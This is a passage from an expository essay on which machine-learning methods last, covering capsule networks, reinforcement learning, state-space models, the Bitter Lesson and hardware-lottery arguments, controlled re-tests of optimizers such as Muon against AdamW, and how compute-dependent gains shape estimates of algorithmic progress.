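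"Dynamic Routing Between Capsules" reported a clear benefit from routing only on overlapping digits, where three rounds cut the error from 7.5% to 5.2% compared with one. A single round does no real routing, because the weights never leave their equal starting values. On single digits, the error was 0.34% with one round and 0.35% with three. When the network also had to redraw the digit, three rounds lowered the error from 0.29% to 0.25%, a difference of four digits in 10,000.

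Later tests of capsule networks were less favorable. Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019), in *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, compared five routing algorithms and found that they often did worse than equal or random weights. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, found no sign of the trees of parts and wholes in 121 capsule architectures. In one design with 16 capsules per layer, only about six were still active by the fourth layer. In two of the middle layers, each capsule effectively sent its output to fewer than two destinations, almost regardless of the image. Mitterreiter and colleagues traced the inactive capsules to vanishing gradients, in which the signal that adjusts a link becomes too weak to have any effect.

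The best capsule network that Mitterreiter and colleagues could find had reached 60% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, while the best convolutional networks and transformers had reached 90% or more.

Researchers still use capsules. *Multi-Scale Fruit Capsules* (2026) uses them to recognise fruit, and *Multiple Additive Neural Networks for Structured and Unstructured Data* (2026) uses them because they work well on small datasets. Researchers can keep publishing papers on a method in such niches long after it has stopped being a candidate to replace the standard one.

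### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is much older than the other four methods. It had famous successes in the 2010s, when DeepMind's systems learned to play Atari games from the screen and, in 2016, beat a leading professional at Go. Many researchers still doubted that it would be useful outside games, because it needed so many attempts. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018), Alex Irpan, a researcher at Google, noted that one of the best Atari systems needed about 83 hours of play to reach human level at games that most people pick up within minutes. In 2016, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, had compared intelligence to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the cake itself and reinforcement learning as only the cherry on top.

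LeCun's cake analogy describes fairly well how developers now train language models, but reinforcement learning, the cherry, mattered more than the analogy suggests. Pretraining removed much of the difficulty that Irpan described. Suppose a task takes 20 correct steps in a row, with ten options at each step. A learner that chooses at random succeeds once in 10²⁰ attempts, so it practically never gets a reward. A pretrained model that chooses correctly 90% of the time succeeds in about 12% of attempts, so it gets plenty of rewards to learn from.

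Developers applied reinforcement learning to chat models before reasoning models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to score well with that predictor. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. For reasoning models, developers often use a program to check answers and reward the correct ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, and accuracy on a mathematics competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6% to 71%.

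The idea of learning from rewards has lasted for decades, while the algorithms have changed. DeepMind's Atari system estimated the value of each possible move. Developers of language models mostly use policy-gradient methods, which directly raise the probability of outputs that earned a reward. The number of papers on learning from rewards has not dipped since 2017, so the revival was in its reputation for practical use rather than in the amount of research.

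### State-space models

A transformer's attention layers compare every token (a word or piece of a word) with the tokens before it, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A state-space model instead carries a running summary *h* and updates it with each new token *x*:

*h*ₜ = *A* *h*ₜ₋₁ + *B* *x*ₜ,  *y*ₜ = *C* *h*ₜ

*A*, *B* and *C* are learned matrices, and *y* is the output. If a text becomes 1,000 times longer, attention needs about a million times as many comparisons, while the state-space model needs only 1,000 times as many updates. The drawback is that *h* is a fixed-size summary of the earlier text, so it can lose exact wording that a transformer could still look up.

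In 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba, which carries a summary of the text from token to token. The current token affects how the model updates and reads this summary, so the model can retain some information and discard the rest. They reported that a Mamba model with about 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size and generated text up to five times as fast as a transformer of similar size. Recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which transformers displaced in the late 2010s, also carried a summary from word to word, but Mamba's version trains efficiently on modern chips.

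Khanbayov and Kurban compare state-space models to vision transformers in 2020–21, which were then marginal in computer vision but later displaced the incumbent method. But state-space models accounted for only 0.2% of papers in 2025, and the comparison is to a method that succeeded, while most marginal methods stay marginal.

Released models are better evidence, and they point to a mixture of Mamba layers and attention. In 2024 a few companies released models built only from Mamba layers, such as Mistral's Codestral Mamba. The better-known releases of 2025 combined Mamba layers with attention, including Nvidia's Nemotron-H, the Falcon-H1 models from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, and IBM's Granite 4.0. The hybrid Granite models have nine Mamba layers for every attention layer, and the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-H has attention in only 4 of its 52 layers. Nvidia kept the mixture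 in its Nemotron 3 series, which began in December 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, from February 2026, combines attention with a close relative of state-space models.

Judging from open models, state-space layers seem able to do most of what attention does, but developers still want some attention for exact recall. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the full designs of their leading models, so outsiders can't tell whether those models also combine the two.

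### The Bitter Lesson and the hardware lottery

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. He attributes this to the falling cost of computing. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, which would make expert knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. Building in that knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a simpler method that can use more computing power overtakes the system.

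Sutton's first example is chess, where the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Two decades later, programs that used search and learning from self-play succeeded at Go. In speech recognition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Deep learning later replaced those statistical methods, using even less built-in knowledge and more computation.

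Hooker (2020) coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. The main example is deep neural networks, which became practical only when suitable chips arrived. In 2012 researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later others did comparable work with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

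Neither author set out to explain all five histories, but their arguments have implications for each.

| Method | Implication of Sutton's argument | Implication of Hooker's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-by-layer pretraining | Learning from unlabelled data should last; no verdict on training one layer at a time | Fast chips should favour training the whole network at once |
| Adversarial networks | No clear winner, since diffusion is equally general | No clear winner on training; adversarial networks are cheaper to run |
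| Capsule networks | Should lose, because they build in ideas about objects and space | Should lose, because routing runs badly on existing chips |
| Reinforcement learning | Should win, because it can keep learning from more attempts | Should win once the learner is a model that runs well on existing chips |
| State-space models | No clear winner, since transformers are equally general | Should lose until someone adapts them to existing chips |

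Adversarial networks are the hardest case for both essays to explain. They need one pass through a network to make an image, while diffusion models need many, so if fit with the hardware decided which method won, adversarial networks should have won. Sutton's essay could be defended on the grounds that diffusion makes better use of extra computation, but that argument would have been much harder to make in 2019. Diffusion's more stable training explains the outcome better than either essay does.

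Capsule networks are the most useful case because both arguments imply that they would fail, but for different reasons. Sutton warned against building in simple ways to think about "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries", and capsules build in assumptions about nearly all of these. His essay doesn't mention capsules, but it appeared in March 2019, before most of the negative results, so it is close to an advance prediction.

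Capsules were also hard to run efficiently on existing hardware. Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine Learning Systems Are Stuck in a Rut*, tried to run a convolutional form of capsules on graphics chips and Google's AI chips. The fastest approach was to rebuild the capsule operations out of standard ones, which meant copying and rearranging about 100 times more data than necessary. They attributed this to software that experts had tuned by hand for a small set of popular operations, which left all others far slower. Hooker uses capsules as an example of research that this kind of specialisation discourages.

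Slow chips can't fully explain the failure of capsule networks. Routing failed to beat random weights in small experiments that existing hardware could handle, and Mitterreiter and colleagues found inactive capsules in networks working on small images. *FastCaps* (2025) describes a way to run capsules on reconfigurable chips by removing parts of the network and simplifying the routing, but faster routing would help little if routing doesn't do what its inventors intended. The evidence favours a flaw in the method itself, though better tools would have allowed more experiments, and someone might have found a fix.

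### Objections and replies

Successful methods also contain human knowledge, which is the obvious objection to Sutton. The roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out, in a reply published within days of the essay, that convolution builds in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. Sutton allowed for this, writing that modern vision systems keep convolution and certain invariances. Transformers, which assume less about images, have since caught up with convolutional networks, as Sutton would expect. But the best ImageNet scores that Mitterreiter and colleagues cite are 90.9% for a transformer and 90.0% for a convolutional network, so the built-in assumption was only a small disadvantage by then.

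It is also unclear what counts as a "general" method. Large language models use a great deal of computation, but they learn from text that people wrote, and in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton questioned whether they are an example of the bitter lesson. If such a successful method can count either for or against the argument, the argument is not much help in choosing the next method. Researchers could improve it by measuring how a method's advantage changes as computing power grows, which they can do before the outcome is known.

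Hooker's argument has a different weakness. Showing that a better idea lost because of hardware requires knowing how it would have done on other hardware, which Hooker concedes is hard to test. Without such a test, supporters of any failed method can attribute its failure to hardware.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can influence chip design, and recommends writing algorithms for expected hardware before it is widely available, which also creates demand for it. Mamba's history partly supports this, although its designers changed the algorithm and not the chip. They organised the calculation around the memory of graphics chips, and in 2024 reworked the model so that most of its computation consists of matrix multiplications, which those chips do fastest. Hooker could fairly reply that this is still a hardware lottery, because the idea spread only after someone had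 adapted it to what the hardware already did well.

The two essays disagree most about what computing power is. Sutton treats it as a general resource that keeps getting cheaper. Hooker's argument implies that only certain operations get cheaper, which favors methods that happen to use them. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this argument to language models. Chips designed for transformers make transformers more attractive, and could lead the field to neglect text diffusion, which generates a passage by refining all of it at once, even if text diffusion would be better in the long run. If that is right, the transformer is likely to last longer than its merits alone would justify, and forecasters have reason to watch chip design, because changes there could break the trend.

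### What five cases can support

Layer-by-layer pretraining became unnecessary when simpler methods solved the same problem, and reinforcement learning became far more useful once pretraining supplied a good starting point. Both cases are reasons to ask what obstacle a new method removes and whether something simpler might remove it too.

These five histories can't provide a base rate, because the methods are all famous and were chosen as examples after their outcomes were at least partly known. They therefore don't show that general ideas usually outlive specific techniques.

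That conclusion would also depend on how broadly the idea is described. Sabour and colleagues called their routing a kind of parallel attention, and it resembles the attention in transformers, which a different team at Google had published a few months earlier. Both turn the scalar products of vectors into weights that determine where information goes. If the general idea of capsules was to let the input determine which parts of a network communicate, it is now in nearly every large language model. The narrower idea of building a tree of parts and wholes for each image has not worked beyond small datasets. Both descriptions are accurate, so anyone forecasting whether an idea will last has to choose a description before the outcome is known.

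## Controlled re-tests of claimed improvements

Capsule routing looked like an improvement until other researchers compared it with using equal or random weights. Few published methods get that kind of check. The evidence for a new method is usually a comparison run by its inventors, who have more reason to tune their own method than the old one. In a controlled re-test, someone trains both methods under the same conditions and puts the same effort into tuning each. The most thorough recent re-tests concern optimizers, where the claims are numerical and so easy to check.

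### Ten rivals to AdamW

Backpropagation produces a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each of a network's weights (the strengths of its links) to reduce the error. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into actual changes. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, changes each weight *w* separately:

*w* ← *w* − η *m* / (√*v* + ε) − ηλ*w*

Here *m* is a running average of recent gradients for that weight, *v* is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The learning rate η sets the size of the steps, and the weight decay λ pulls weights towards zero. Researchers choose such settings, called hyperparameters, before training starts, and tuning means searching for good values.

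Muon, an optimizer introduced in 2024, updates a weight matrix as a whole. It takes the averaged gradient *M* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where Σ holds the strength of the update in each of several independent directions, and replaces it with approximately *UV*ᵀ. This gives every direction about the same strength, so a few strong ones can't dominate.

Papers have typically claimed that new optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2025) compared ten alternatives with AdamW on models of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.2 billion parameters. The amount of training text ranged from one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount, a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter.

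They tuned every optimizer, including AdamW, in three stages:

1. On the smaller models, they changed one hyperparameter at a time, tried each value on a grid, and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until nothing helped.
2. They worked out which hyperparameters had best values that shifted with model size or amount of data, and re-tuned only those in six further settings.
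3. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, they fitted a formula to the best values found so far and used its predictions. As a check, they ran a full search for AdamW at that size, and the predicted values came within 0.003 of the best loss.

To measure speedup, Wen and colleagues fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at different amounts of data. If a new optimizer reaches a given loss after 10 billion tokens and the curve shows that AdamW would need 13 billion, the speedup is 1.3×.

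Much of the claimed advantage came from a poorly tuned baseline. Several papers had taken AdamW's settings from the GPT-3 recipe. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. An optimizer no better than AdamW could therefore have seemed up to twice as fast if its inventors tuned its learning rate but not AdamW's.

No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the well-tuned baseline. The four that work on whole matrices (Muon, Soap, Kron and Scion) did best, at about 1.3× for models up to half a billion parameters. Three refinements of AdamW gave smaller gains, and two memory-saving methods roughly matched AdamW. Sophia gave no significant speedup, though its inventors had claimed 2×. At 1.2 billion parameters, even the best methods were only about 1.1× as fast. That reduces the data needed to reach a given loss by 9%, compared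 with 50% for a 2× speedup.

Even that small gain did not appear in the benchmark scores. After training on 193 billion tokens, the largest AdamW model averaged 67.2% across ten benchmarks, and the Muon model averaged 67.0%.

The ranking also depended on how long training lasted. Muon led at one to four times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. Loss curves sometimes crossed during training, so comparing optimizers halfway through could give the wrong ranking.

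### A second study with different winners

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained about 2,900 models, with up to 720 million parameters, and got a different ranking. Their best methods were AdEMAMix, which adds a second, much slower running average of gradients to AdamW, and MARS, which corrects the gradient to reduce noise. Wen and colleagues had found MARS clearly behind Muon.

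Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, the number of tokens a model processes before each weight update. Small batches give noisy gradients, which should favour methods that average the noise away. The most heavily tuned experiments by Semenov and colleagues used batches of about 20,000 and 130,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000.

Batch size is probably part of the explanation, but it fits AdEMAMix better than MARS. Semenov and colleagues found that MARS did poorly with their smallest batches and improved as the batches grew. Both optimizers still led at 720 million parameters, with batches of a million tokens. For those larger runs, Wen and colleagues point to tuning instead. Their best learning rates were 0.004 to 0.008, while Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002, partly carried over from smaller models. Wen and colleagues did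 not test AdEMAMix, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other about the overall winner.

Semenov and colleagues also showed how much the result of a re-test can depend on details that seem minor. The original Muon, which applied no weight decay to the matrices it updates, did worse than AdamW with small batches and deteriorated as models grew. A version with weight decay did well in every setup they tried, so testing only the original would have led to rejecting the method. In another experiment, AdamW beat Soap at 583 million parameters once they changed three routine settings that an earlier comparison had taken from a popular codebase.

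*OmniOpt* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a third benchmark, covered models from 60 million to 1 billion parameters and also found no single winner. Rankings changed with model size, the length of text the model reads at once, and the type of task.

### What happened to Muon

Developers of large models have adopted Muon widely since these studies first appeared. Most leading open models are now mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative sub-networks and use only a few for each token. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026) reports that developers used Muon to train the weight matrices of most of these models, including DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The American company Arcee used it to train a 400-billion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens (*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026). Nvidia, however, stayed with AdamW for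 Nemotron 3 Ultra.

Adoption is good evidence that Muon works at scale, since a failed run of that size would be very expensive. It is weaker evidence for the original claim, as given in Xu's *Survey of Optimizers* (2026), that Muon matches AdamW with about 52% of the compute. The *DeepSeek-V4* report (2026) cites faster convergence and better stability as the reasons for choosing Muon. Muon also needs less memory, because it stores one running average for each weight it updates, while AdamW stores two. A developer could sensibly choose Muon for stability or memory even if it were only slightly faster.

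Wen and colleagues extended their fitted curves to 7 billion parameters and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at that size, given the Chinchilla amount of data. Results from Nvidia count against this prediction. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Muon and SOAP consistently reached a lower loss than AdamW in models of 8 to 72 billion parameters, some trained on trillions of tokens. The two optimizers' advantage grew with batch size, and they still trained well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, at which AdamW got worse.

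But this tested the prediction only indirectly. The batches were far larger than in the earlier studies, most of the models were mixtures of experts, and Khona and colleagues used a matching rule to transfer learning rates between optimizers instead of tuning them for each optimizer. The benchmark results were mixed. A 72-billion-parameter model trained with Muon and doubled batches averaged higher than one trained with AdamW on coding tests (63.5% against 59.0%) but lower on mathematics (80.8% against 84.0%).

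In smaller tests from late 2026, Muon also got more out of the same data. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon with AdamW on four tasks, using five random seeds for each, and Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs. With equal time instead of equal data, AdamW won on both language models. Muon's calculations took up 56–70% of training time in the study's standard implementation, against 6–9% for AdamW. But the language models had at most 34 million parameters, and Wen and colleagues put the extra time below 10% with good software. Even so, if the gain in data efficiency is only 1.1×, a 10% slower step would cancel it.

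### Re-tests in other areas

Researchers had found the same problem in several other areas of machine learning before they turned to optimizers for language models. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven versions of generative adversarial networks. Most could reach similar scores with enough tuning and random restarts, and none consistently beat one of the original 2014 designs. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2018) automatically tuned the LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997, and two newer designs that had supposedly overtaken it. The LSTM beat both on two standard collections of text.

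In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) tried to reproduce 18 neural methods for recommending products or films, all from leading conferences, and could do so with reasonable effort for only seven. Simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, often beat six of the seven, and the last did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) examined about a dozen ways to train a network to place similar images close together. Papers had claimed that newer methods more than doubled the accuracy of those from around 2006, but under equal conditions the newer ones were only marginally better.

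The standard reference for transformers is *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021), which tested more than 40 proposed changes on a model with 223 million parameters. Most did not help. Those that did were usually small changes, made the model bigger or slower, or came from the codebase used for the test. That last group suggests that some gains depend on the surrounding software. Faulty re-implementation is a less likely explanation, since Narang and colleagues asked the developers of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct.

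Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes. They first trained the unmodified model three times to see how much its average score on 12 benchmarks varied by chance, and then corrected for the number of changes tested. Two changes passed at 1.2 billion parameters: Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, and HybridNorm. HybridNorm then failed to train at 3 billion parameters with each of three random seeds.

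| Re-test | Claimed improvements tested | Survivors | Main causes of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucic and colleagues | 6 alternatives to an original adversarial network | None consistently | Unequal tuning and restarts |
| Melis and colleagues | 2 successors to the LSTM | None | Poorly tuned LSTM |
| Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues | 18 recommendation methods, 7 of them reproducible | None consistently | Weak baselines; results nobody could reproduce |
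| Musgrave and colleagues | About a dozen metric learning methods | Marginal gains only | Unequal networks; tuning on test data |
| Narang and colleagues | More than 40 changes to the transformer | A minority | Possible dependence on one codebase or task |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 optimizers | 7 beat AdamW, none by 2× | Poorly tuned AdamW; small models |
| Zhao and colleagues | 19 changes to the transformer | 2 at 1.2 billion parameters, 1 at 3 billion | Gains within noise; unstable training |

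How many improvements hold up depends heavily on the criterion. Seven of the ten optimizers pass if they only have to beat AdamW, but none pass if they have to deliver a twofold speedup. The optimizers' claimed speedups were usually exaggerated, while many of the changes to the transformer didn't help at all.

Softpick's success is less certain than it looks. Zhao and colleagues estimated the variation between baseline runs from only three runs, but treated that estimate as exact. Comparing three Softpick runs directly with three baseline runs gives a *p*-value of 0.0053, the probability of a difference at least that large if Softpick had no effect. Multiplying by 19 to account for the number of tests gives 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

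### How a false gain arises

Suppose a team invents an optimizer that is exactly as good as AdamW. If they spend weeks tuning it but take AdamW's settings from an older paper, their optimizer will probably look better. Using identical settings for both would also be unfair, because different optimizers need different settings. For instance, the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. Even careful researchers can get the comparison wrong. Sophia's inventors tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software did not fully shuffle the training data, and Wen and colleagues found that this made the best rate for AdamW much lower than usual.

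Next, the team trains each model once. A run's random seed sets its starting weights and often the order of the data, so changing the seed slightly changes the result. *LoopTitan* (2026) uses three seeds to compare a model that reuses some of its parameters with a control that does not. The reusing model had the lower loss with the first seed, but the control did with the other two. Seeds matter much less when the true difference is large. In the same study, switching one model from AdamW to Muon lowered the loss by nearly 40 times the typical variation between seeds.

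Luck distorts results more when a team reports the best of many runs. If 100 settings were all equally good, the best of 100 runs would still score about 2.5 standard deviations above average. *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (2018) found that the best results in such a search usually came from a lucky seed. Its remedy was to retrain the model seven times with the best settings and report the average and the spread.

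The team may also compare the models too early. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards zero at the end of training, and some methods gain more from this than others. A method can also improve quickly at first and then level off. With batches of about 130,000 tokens, Semenov and colleagues found that nearly every method beat AdamW on runs of 1 to 2 billion tokens, but several lost that lead on longer runs. Settings chosen on short runs can also be wrong for longer ones. Hernanz tuned Muon on 0.5 billion tokens and then found that halving the chosen learning rate worked slightly better on 1 billion. In metric learning, many papers chose when to stop training by checking accuracy on the test data, which makes random fluctuations look like progress.

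Some papers report a result from a small model and imply that it will hold for large ones. *Three-Phase Transformer*, by Abu Ayyash (2026), reports that a redesigned transformer with 123 million parameters needed 1.93 times fewer training steps than a standard one. The design is named after its division of the model's internal signal into three parts, but a check with three seeds found no clear difference between three parts and one. Other features of the design may still help, but the small-model result doesn't show how much of the gain would remain in a model ten times larger.

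The errors from a poorly tuned baseline and from testing only small models multiply. If an optimizer has a real speedup of 1.3× on small models but is compared with an AdamW baseline that trains at two-thirds of its potential speed, the apparent speedup is 1.3 ÷ ⅔, or 1.95×. If the real speedup then shrinks to 1.1× on a larger model, about nine-tenths of the claimed improvement is gone, although the optimizer is still slightly better than a well-tuned AdamW. Describing its speedup requires a formula that varies with compute, rather than a single figure.

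### Tests too weak to find a real gain

Two methods can also look equal because the test is too insensitive to show their differences. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports this for Canon layers, which add a learned mixture of each token and the three before it to the model's representation of that token. In carefully tuned models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, most differences between architectures disappeared, including most of the benefit of Canon layers, although the layers had clearly helped much smaller models trained on artificial tasks.

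Allen-Zhu then trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens each. In all four settings that compared ordinary transformers with and without Canon layers, the worst run with Canon layers had a higher average score across 13 benchmarks than the best run without them. The gain was 0.8 to 1.5 points. At 8 billion parameters, the Canon model reached the same MMLU accuracy with about 30% fewer tokens.

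Each of the largest runs cost about $100,000, so Allen-Zhu trained the transformers at two learning rates instead of repeating seeds. The version with Canon layers did better in all eight matched pairs. If the layers had no effect and the pairs were independent, the chance of that would be 1 in 256. But all runs of a given size shared a seed and data order, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that. Allen-Zhu also invented Canon layers, so this is not an independent re-test. The baseline seems to have been well tuned, though, since the ordinary 8-billion-parameter transformer scored 2.5 points higher than one that Nvidia had trained on the same data with the same budget.

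The result casts doubt on some of the negative findings about transformers. Zhao and colleagues trained their 1.2-billion-parameter models on only 23 billion tokens, and Allen-Zhu found that real differences could vanish even with more than four times as many. Baseline scores varied with a standard deviation of about 0.21 points, and after correcting for 19 tests, a change had to gain about 0.63 points to count as an improvement. A change with a true gain of half a point would pass only about 27% of the time, so several changes in the "no clear effect" group could be real improvements of that size.

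They also did not tune each method separately. A fixed recipe shows whether a change works without retuning, but a method that needs different settings can fail such a test. Tuning matters for Muon as well. Akhtar and colleagues estimated that picking one of their 23 candidate settings at random would leave Muon 13.7% short of its best result on average, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. A re-test with little tuning would therefore tend to favour AdamW, the older method.

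### The share of all improvements that would survive

We can't estimate from these studies how many published improvements are real, because nobody chose the methods at random. Researchers are more likely to re-test claims they doubt, and papers that overturn a field's results get more attention than papers that confirm them. Both make the failure rate look too high. But re-tests also favour well-known methods with public code, which are probably better than average, and this lowers the observed rate. Zhao and colleagues say that their set is neither a census nor a random sample.

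The recommendation study came closest to a systematic sample, since it started from papers at particular conferences. But 11 of its 18 methods couldn't be reproduced, and those may still work. On that evidence, the share of genuine improvements could be anywhere from none to 11 in 18. A better estimate would need a random sample of published claims, with a tuning budget and a success criterion fixed in advance.

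Passing a re-test may still be some evidence that a method will last. Three of the ideas that helped in the 2021 transformer study are now standard in large language models: SwiGLU (a gated activation function), RMS normalisation (a simpler way to normalise signals) and mixtures of experts. Others that helped, such as product key memory and mixtures of softmaxes, have not become standard. A method that fails a re-test can also still be adopted in modified form. Hyper-connections, which give a model several parallel paths between layers, lowered the average score by 2 points in the tests by Zhao and colleagues and failed to train at 3 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* nevertheless describes a model that uses a version of them with added constraints.

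## Experiments on whether a method's advantage grows with compute

In the controlled re-tests, the speedups of new optimizers shrank as models grew. Other methods gain a larger advantage as developers use more compute. A comparison at one model size can't distinguish the two cases, so researchers train models with the new and older methods at a range of sizes and compare the curves. This matters for durability because training compute has grown severalfold a year, so a method whose advantage grows with compute becomes harder for older methods to match every year.

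### Compute-equivalent gain

A new method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same loss as an old one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define it as a function of compute instead of a single number. If the old method reaches some loss with compute *C*, and the new method reaches it with *C*/*f*(*C*), the gain is *f*(*C*).

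How *f* depends on *C* follows from the two methods' scaling laws. Some of a language model's loss is irreducible, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers subtract that part and model the rest, the reducible loss, as a power of compute, *C*. Suppose the reducible loss is *a* · *C*^(−α) for the old method and *b* · *C*^(−β) for the new one.

1. The new method matches the old one at a compute *C*′ for which *b* · *C*′^(−β) = *a* · *C*^(−α).
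2. Solving for *C*′ gives *C*′ = (*b*/*a*)^(1/β) · *C*^(α/β).
3. Dividing *C* by *C*′ gives *f*(*C*) = (*a*/*b*)^(1/β) · *C*^(1 − α/β).

If α and β are equal, the gain does not depend on compute, *C*. The gain grows with *C* if β is larger than α and shrinks if β is smaller. For example, if α/β is 0.8, the gain grows as *C*^0.2, so a thousandfold rise in compute multiplies it by about 4. A method that halved the compute needed in a small experiment would then reduce it to about an eighth in a run a thousand times larger.

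The two curves cross where *C* = (*b*/*a*)^(1/(β − α)). Below that point, the method with the better exponent does worse, so comparisons at small compute could all favor the method that does worse at scale.

Published figures also differ in which method's compute they use. If *C* is the new method's compute, the gain grows as *C*^(β/α − 1), and the same thousandfold rise in *C* multiplies the gain by 5.6 instead of 4.

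### Accounting for a 22,000-fold gain

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). Gundlach and colleagues estimated the total efficiency gain over the period at about 22,000-fold and tried to identify which inventions had produced it.

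The first experiments were ablations, which remove one component at a time. Each one replaced a modern part of a 3.6-million-parameter transformer with an older one, retuned the learning rate, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Moving the normalisation step to its modern position gave a gain of 1.87×, a newer way of encoding word positions gave 1.44×, and the SwiGLU activation function gave 1.17×. Different schedules for lowering the learning rate changed the result by less than 5%. Papers that introduced such improvements generally reported larger gains than later papers or these ablations did.

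Multiplying the separately measured gains also predicted a 21.7-fold cut in compute at that loss, but going from an LSTM to a modern transformer cut it 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to a Model T engine, which would run worse in a modern car than in a Model T. Swapping one part at a time makes each improvement look more valuable than it was.

Published estimates for mixtures of experts (2×), better datasets (3×) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6×) raised the total to about 76-fold, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

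Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at many sizes. The fitted exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.093 for the modern transformer, and 0.089 for a transformer with parts from around 2017. The modern transformer's gain over the LSTM rose from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 29-fold at a lower loss. They extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the largest training runs of 2023:

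| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× |
| Better division of compute between model size and data (the "Chinchilla" correction) | 3.7× |
| Changes whose gain does not depend on scale | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

Because gains multiply, it is natural to divide credit by their logarithms. The two changes that depend on scale then account for 88% of the total, and the move from the LSTM to the transformer alone accounts for 72%. (The paper's abstract gives a higher total, 6,930-fold.) The reconstructed total is smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5, but over 11 years the two amount to similar annual gains, 2.1× and 2.5× respectively.

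### How growing compute can look like steady invention

If this reconstruction is roughly right, a smooth trend in "algorithmic progress" doesn't require a steady flow of new algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) gives an example. Suppose developers switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and invented nothing afterwards, but kept building larger models. If the transformer's gain over the LSTM was ten times as large at 2025 scale as at 2018 scale, the usual method would yield an estimate of a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, or nearly 40% a year, even though the algorithms had not changed after 2018.

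The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The efficiency of these models improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2× relative to ordinary transformers, which is a rate of zero. Both rates are correct, but neither measures how quickly researchers are finding better methods now.

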